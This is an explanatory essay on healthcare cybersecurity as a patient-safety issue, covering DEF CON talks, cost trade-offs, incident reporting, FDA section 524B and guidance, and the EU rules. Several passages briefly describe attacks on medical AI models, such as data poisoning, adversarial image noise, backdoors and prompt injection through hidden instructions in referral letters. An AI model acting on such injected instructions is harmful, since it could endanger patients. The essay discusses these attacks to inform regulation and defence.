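Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully, who co-direct a centre for healthcare cybersecurity at the University of California San Diego, argued at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2026 that cybersecurity is patient safety. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they blamed policymakers for part of the problem. A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, paid hospitals more the sooner they adopted electronic health records, and security was not a major consideration. Tully said regulation still focuses on keeping patients' data private and neglects keeping medical services available. David Nathans, who headed information security at Stryker during the March attack, spoke at the same conference about responding to it, according to Archimedes, the medical-device security group he now directs.

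John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told SiliconANGLE (2026) that ransomware is an attack on the patients inside a hospital and on everyone who depends on it. ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, makes the same case in *Modern Cyber Defenses*, which describes medication orders vanishing and critical equipment shutting down. The FDA has adopted the argument as policy, and its current guidance includes a section headed "Cybersecurity is Part of Device Safety". Security companies, which profit if hospitals accept the argument, make it too. Their financial interest is a reason to check their figures, but it does not make the argument wrong.

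Accepting that cybersecurity is patient safety would change how staff train. *Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a proposal that doctors and nurses prepare for cyberattacks as firefighters prepare for major fires, even if they expect them to be rare. In a statement published by the American Hospital Association, Riggi advises hospitals to be ready to work without technology for 30 days or longer. A one-hour exercise with paper forms would not show whether a ward could manage that. According to *In the News*, from the UCSD Center for Healthcare Cybersecurity, the centre has worked on a portable backup network for hospitals whose own systems are down.

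### Could the money save more lives elsewhere?

A hospital that spends money on security has less for nurses and scanners. One that is already losing money might have to leave a ward post vacant to pay for a new firewall. Dameff acknowledged at DEF CON that many rural hospitals lose money and depend on their communities to survive.

A rough calculation shows the objection is serious. The Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give hospitals $1.3 billion for security, according to the National Law Review's *Congressional Action on Health Care Cybersecurity*. The study by Neprash and colleagues implies about 12 Medicare deaths a year from ransomware between 2016 and 2021. If this money halved that number for ten years, it would prevent about 60 deaths at a cost of nearly $22 million each. Many other safety measures would probably save more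 lives for the same money.

But the calculation leaves out injuries, delayed operations, patients with other insurance and any increase in attacks since 2021. It also leaves out the money that attacks take away from care. Change Healthcare was processing about half of all US medical claims when ransomware disabled it. Many providers could not collect payments, and some had to reduce services.

A hospital can also choose measures, such as tested backups and practice in working on paper, that help during a power cut or a failed software update as well as an attack. The patient-safety argument implies that hospitals should compare security with infection control and staffing by how much harm each prevents for the money, so it does not justify every security purchase.

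### Security controls that slow treatment

Security measures can also harm patients directly if they make staff wait. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann looked for this effect in *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality* (2019). They combined a US government list of hospital data breaches with Medicare's quality scores for 3,025 hospitals from 2012 to 2016, and compared changes in the scores at hospitals that had suffered a breach with changes at those that had not.

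In the three years after a breach, the time from a patient's arrival to an electrocardiogram rose by as much as 2.7 minutes. Doctors aim to do this test within 10 minutes when they suspect a heart attack. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or 36 more deaths per 10,000 patients.

The researchers think that the security measures hospitals introduced after a breach, such as stricter logins, slowed staff down. That is plausible, but they worked from breach records and quality scores and did not time logins. A breach can also bring lawsuits, costs and management changes, any of which might affect care. A delay of under three minutes may not fully explain the rise in deaths. If it doesn't, either the new controls also slowed later steps in treatment or something else had gone wrong at these hospitals.

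The study is still a good reason to test security controls on a working ward before making them permanent. Anyone who accepts the patient-safety argument should count a login that delays an electrocardiogram as a safety fault, so the study does not really contradict that argument. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) likewise says that device manufacturers should ensure that a measure against one kind of risk does not accidentally create another. A hospital could apply the same rule by timing how long staff take to reach a patient's record before and after it changes the login.

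### Accident rates and deliberate attacks

The comparison with infection control and medication safety fails in one respect. Safety engineers usually estimate how often a part fails and how bad the result would be, which works for accidents because past failures are a fair guide to future ones.

An infusion pump might have two safety checks, each of which fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together about once in a million times. But if both run on software with the same flaw, an attacker who finds it can disable them together when the patient most needs them. Bacteria can become resistant to drugs, but an attacker can also deliberately look for weaknesses, such as a ward with too few nurses. The one-in-a-million estimate is useless against such an attack, even if the engineers measured both failure rates correctly.

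The FDA accepts this difference. Its guidance separates security risk management from the safety process in ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. Manufacturers should consider how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much a patient could suffer. They should also repeat the assessment during the product's life, because new methods of attack may defeat existing protections.

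This replaces an unreliable number with a judgement, and two experts may disagree about how easy a flaw is to exploit. Assuming the worst about everything would not help either, because no device can be completely secure, according to the guidance, and a manufacturer would never know when to stop adding protections. So the objection is right about methods but does not undermine the goal. A hospital can assign security to the committee that oversees infections and drug errors, as long as the committee does not wait for an accident rate before acting.

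### Should doctors tell patients?

If an attack on a medical model is a patient-safety event, doctors have a duty to tell patients about it, just as they do with a wrong drug dose. Patients who know that a diagnosis may be wrong can ask for a new scan or a biopsy before agreeing to surgery, and those who know that their glucose readings may be wrong can check them with a finger-prick test.

The case for warning every patient in advance is weaker. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the likelihood of an attack on a diagnostic model, and a vague warning could lead people to refuse a tool that helps them. When researchers publicised the flaws in St. Jude's implants, a doctor advised patients to unplug their home transmitters, although the FDA considered the benefits of monitoring greater than the risk. A general warning is more useful when patients can do something about the danger, as with an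 insulin app, than when a hospital runs the model out of their sight.

Clinical research has come closer than ordinary care to a formal rule on disclosing cybersecurity risks. According to the FDA Law Blog's *It's the Law Now* (2023), the FDA's 2022 draft guidance recommended that manufacturers testing a device in people include these risks in the consent form.

After a suspected attack, a hospital may not know whom to tell. Suppose an extortionist claims to have altered five of the 10,000 scans in an archive. Telling all 10,000 patients would alarm 9,995 of them needlessly, and scanning everyone again would expose them to more radiation. Telling nobody, or waiting for proof of which scans were altered, might let a surgeon remove part of a healthy lung. The hospital could start with patients who are about to have irreversible treatment, explain the doubt to them and confirm each diagnosis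 with evidence from outside the archive. It could then work through the others in order of urgency.

### Why incident reports could miss an attack

Hospitals can tell patients only about attacks they detect. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports do not establish causes, as the disputed injuries linked to the TruDi navigation system showed.

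An attack on a model would appear in this system only if several things happened first. Somebody would have to discover that the prediction was wrong, which might take months if the model had missed a slow-growing cancer. They would then have to suspect the model rather than the disease, the image quality or the doctor, and decide to file a report. Even then, the report would probably describe an inaccurate result, as many reports do when there has been no attack. To identify an attack, an investigator would need the original input, the input the model received, the version of the model and a record of who had access to each, which a hospital that kept only the final result could not supply.

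Ordinary errors can hide an attack even if hospitals report every mistake. Suppose a model used across many hospitals misses about 200 cancers a year. By chance alone, the yearly count will usually fall between about 172 and 228. An attacker who causes ten more missed cancers raises the expected total to 210, which is within that range. The FDA's reports also do not show how often doctors used the device, so a rise might only mean that more hospitals had bought it.

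The HITECH Act requires health care providers to report a data breach promptly if it affects 500 or more patients, and smaller ones once a year. At DEF CON, Dameff said that these reports contain too little information to be useful, which leaves the experts who want to help hospitals "flying blind". An attack that changes a model's prediction without exposing anyone's data might not count as a breach.

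A better system would let hospitals report suspected tampering without proof, and would collect the technical evidence along with the patient's outcome. This would require hospitals to keep more data, which would give thieves more to steal. Hospitals could limit that risk by keeping a hash of every input and full copies only of the cases that staff have questioned.

### What section 524B requires

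Congress turned part of the patient-safety argument into law in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a "cyber device" as one that can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and includes software that the manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised.

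The FDA broadly interprets the ability to connect, and a Bluetooth radio or a USB port can be enough. Most connected devices are therefore covered, including an insulin pump that communicates only with a phone. The law has no special category for AI, so a model that reads scans is a cyber device if it meets the three conditions.

A manufacturer that seeks the FDA's authorisation for a cyber device must:

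- submit a plan to find and deal with vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outside researchers
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and provide updates on a regular cycle for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones
- give the FDA a software bill of materials that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

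These duties would have helped in several earlier cases. MedSec said it feared that St. Jude would hide the flaws MedSec had found, and a manufacturer now needs a procedure for handling outside reports of vulnerabilities before it can sell a new implant. The duty to provide updates should prevent another case like the insulin pump that could not be fixed with software, at least while the manufacturer remains in business.

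The law sets no deadline in days. Manufacturers must address vulnerabilities "in a reasonable time", and they choose and justify their own regular cycle for fixing them. A two-month fix might once have been reasonable, but it could be far too slow if attackers can use AI to exploit a newly published flaw within days.

The software list also may not reach the hospitals that need it. Section 524B requires vendors to give it only to the government, although Phil Englert of Health-ISAC says in FedTech that they must give it to customers on demand. A hospital that wants the list should therefore ask for it in the purchase contract.

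#### The power to refuse a submission

The law took effect on 29 March 2023. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that the law does not apply to earlier submissions. Until 1 October 2023, the FDA generally did not intend to refuse submissions just because this information was missing, and worked with manufacturers to obtain it. HealthITSecurity reports that the agency may now refuse to accept an incomplete submission.

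If the FDA refuses a submission at this stage, it does not begin its review. This is a strong incentive, since a manufacturer cannot sell a new device that needs authorisation until the FDA grants it. But acceptance shows only that the submission contains the required documents. The FDA still has to judge during the review whether the protections are adequate.

After a device is sold, its manufacturer must still maintain the required security processes and provide the updates. Failing to do so is a prohibited act under the same law, so the FDA can take action against a company that promises patches and never produces them.

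### The guidance in force

The FDA's guidance explains how manufacturers can meet these requirements. The current version dates from 3 February 2026 and replaces one issued on 27 June 2025. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes the new version as "Level 2" guidance, the category for minor changes and clarifications. The FDA revised the guidance mainly to match new quality-management rules, which had taken effect the day before and incorporate the international standard ISO 13485.

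The duties came from the 2022 law. The updated guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may meet the law in another way, so a hospital has no reason to think that devices authorised in late 2025 are much less secure than those authorised after February 2026. FedTech confused the guidance with the law when it described the update in March as a set of stricter requirements enacted through section 524B.

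Unlike the law, the guidance also covers devices without an internet connection and devices that manufacturers can sell without a premarket submission. The amount of documentation should match the security risk. A simple thermometer with no connection needs little documentation, but one whose readings a machine uses to control treatment needs much more.

#### Poisoning and evasion

The guidance lists five security objectives for all devices, including those that contain AI: authenticity (which includes integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and the ability to receive secure and timely updates. A false glucose reading or a forged scan violates authenticity. Faint adversarial noise is harder to fit into the list when a dishonest clinic adds it to its own photograph before submitting it, because the sender is genuine and authorised, and nobody has altered the file on its way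 to the model.

The FDA addressed attacks on models more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft lists threats including data poisoning, model evasion, model theft and extraction of training data. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how their security testing suits the risks of their model. This is useful because an ordinary penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, would not necessarily include projected gradient descent.

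The draft does not set a minimum accuracy under attack. A minimum would be hard to choose because it would depend on the size of the perturbation and the attacker's knowledge. But without one, a manufacturer might test its model only against a weak attack, so reviewers should ask whether the testers tried to get around the defence.

#### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, a kind of device it had not yet authorised. The agency asked for views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards, among other topics (FDA, 2026). The paper imposes no duties, but it is a first step towards rules for these devices.

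Prompt injection is relevant to all three topics. A device that summarises a referral letter for a doctor carries less risk than one that acts on the letter by ordering a drug. Evaluation before sale would need to include hidden instructions as well as ordinary cases. Monitoring after sale would need to continue as long as the developer keeps changing the underlying model, because an update could weaken a protection that passed the original test.

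*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. They are right that a doctor cannot inspect a closed model for a backdoor. But hospitals control who can add documents to a patient's record, and developers cannot secure that access. If only developers were responsible, hospitals would have less reason to protect it.

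### The European rules

The European Union regulates the same products through two laws. Its Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and covers devices with and without AI. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, with information security as part of risk management. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the devices from working as intended, and state the security measures a hospital's network needs. The regulation does not mention adversarial examples.

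Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The mention of pretrained components matters in medicine because so many diagnostic models start from the same few networks.

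The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the new date depends on why a system is high-risk. It is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those that screen job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Medical devices are in the second group, so the later date applies to most of them. A device counts as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software. The Act also lists emergency triage systems by use, so the earlier date may apply to them.

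That timetable could still change. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a different part of the Act, where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly.

| Rule | Force | What it covers on attacks against AI models | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Binding on manufacturers seeking US authorisation for a cyber device | No specific mention | Submissions from 29 March 2023 |
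| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Advice | Same security objectives for AI as for other devices | Current version, 3 February 2026 |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding on manufacturers selling in the EU | No specific mention, but general duties on security | May 2021 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on developers of high-risk AI | Poisoning and adversarial examples by name | 2 August 2028 for most medical devices |

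EU law is more specific about attacks against models, while US law is more specific about patches and software lists and is already in force. Neither specifies how much resistance is enough. Article 15 of the EU law requires measures only "where appropriate", and since no known defence reliably protects a medical image model from an attacker who understands it, regulators will have to decide what counts as an acceptable failure.

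### What the rules leave out

#### Older devices

Whether Section 524B applies to a device depends on when the manufacturer applied for authorisation, not when a hospital bought it. A manufacturer can keep selling a product authorised in 2021 without meeting the new requirements if it makes no change that needs another review. Sher Baig, chief executive of the security company Cyber Salus, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* that hospitals use equipment for 15 to 20 years. A hospital that bought such a product in 2026 might still be using it in the 2040s.

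According to HealthITSecurity, the law does apply to an older device if the manufacturer later makes a change that needs a premarket review. This gradually brings old products under the new rules, but it could also discourage manufacturers from improving them, because a worthwhile change might require a large security project. A note to the law preserves the FDA's existing authority over the safety of devices authorised before 29 December 2022, and the agency had issued warnings and overseen recalls for insecure devices long before section 524B.

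The AI Act has a similar gap. Its duties for high-risk systems will apply to a system already on the market only if the developer significantly changes its design after those duties take effect.

#### Combinations of products

Section 524B refers to the security of "the device and related systems", and the FDA tells manufacturers to consider hospital networks, update servers and other connected devices. It also tells them to plan for the least secure network on which they expect customers to use the product. Manufacturers who follow this advice should catch some dangers that testing a device by itself would miss.

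Each manufacturer still submits its own product for authorisation, but nobody authorises the combination a patient puts together at home. If an insulin app works with ten phones, four glucose monitors and three pumps, there are 120 possible combinations, before counting different software versions. Every company could meet its own duties, and a leak from the phone could still help an attacker forge believable glucose-monitor readings. No company is clearly responsible for finding such an unsafe combination or warning the patient about it.

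The law also excludes devices in clinical trials, as FDA Law Blog points out, although the FDA has separate recommendations for them. General chatbots and much of the software that summarises medical notes fall outside device law altogether.

#### Hospitals and their suppliers

Section 524B places duties on manufacturers but not on hospitals. A hospital can still connect a well-designed monitor to a network with a default password. The law would also have done nothing about the attacks on Synnovis or Change Healthcare, which disrupted services rather than devices.

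Congress is considering cybersecurity rules for healthcare organisations. The Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act would require minimum security standards, yearly independent audits and tests of whether an organisation can restore its essential functions after an attack. Organisations that missed their audit or reporting duties could face fines of up to $5,000 a day. The bill would provide $1.3 billion, including $800 million for rural hospitals and those serving poorer cities, but every organisation it covers would pay an annual fee. The Senate unanimously passed a separate bill, the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act, on 1 October 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives.

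Buyers can require more than the law does. In the RunSafe survey reported by Cox, 84% of organisations included cybersecurity requirements when they bought equipment, and 56% had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% a year earlier. A large hospital group can refuse an old design or insist on a list of the device's software and a fixed deadline for patches. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer specialists to judge a manufacturer's answers.
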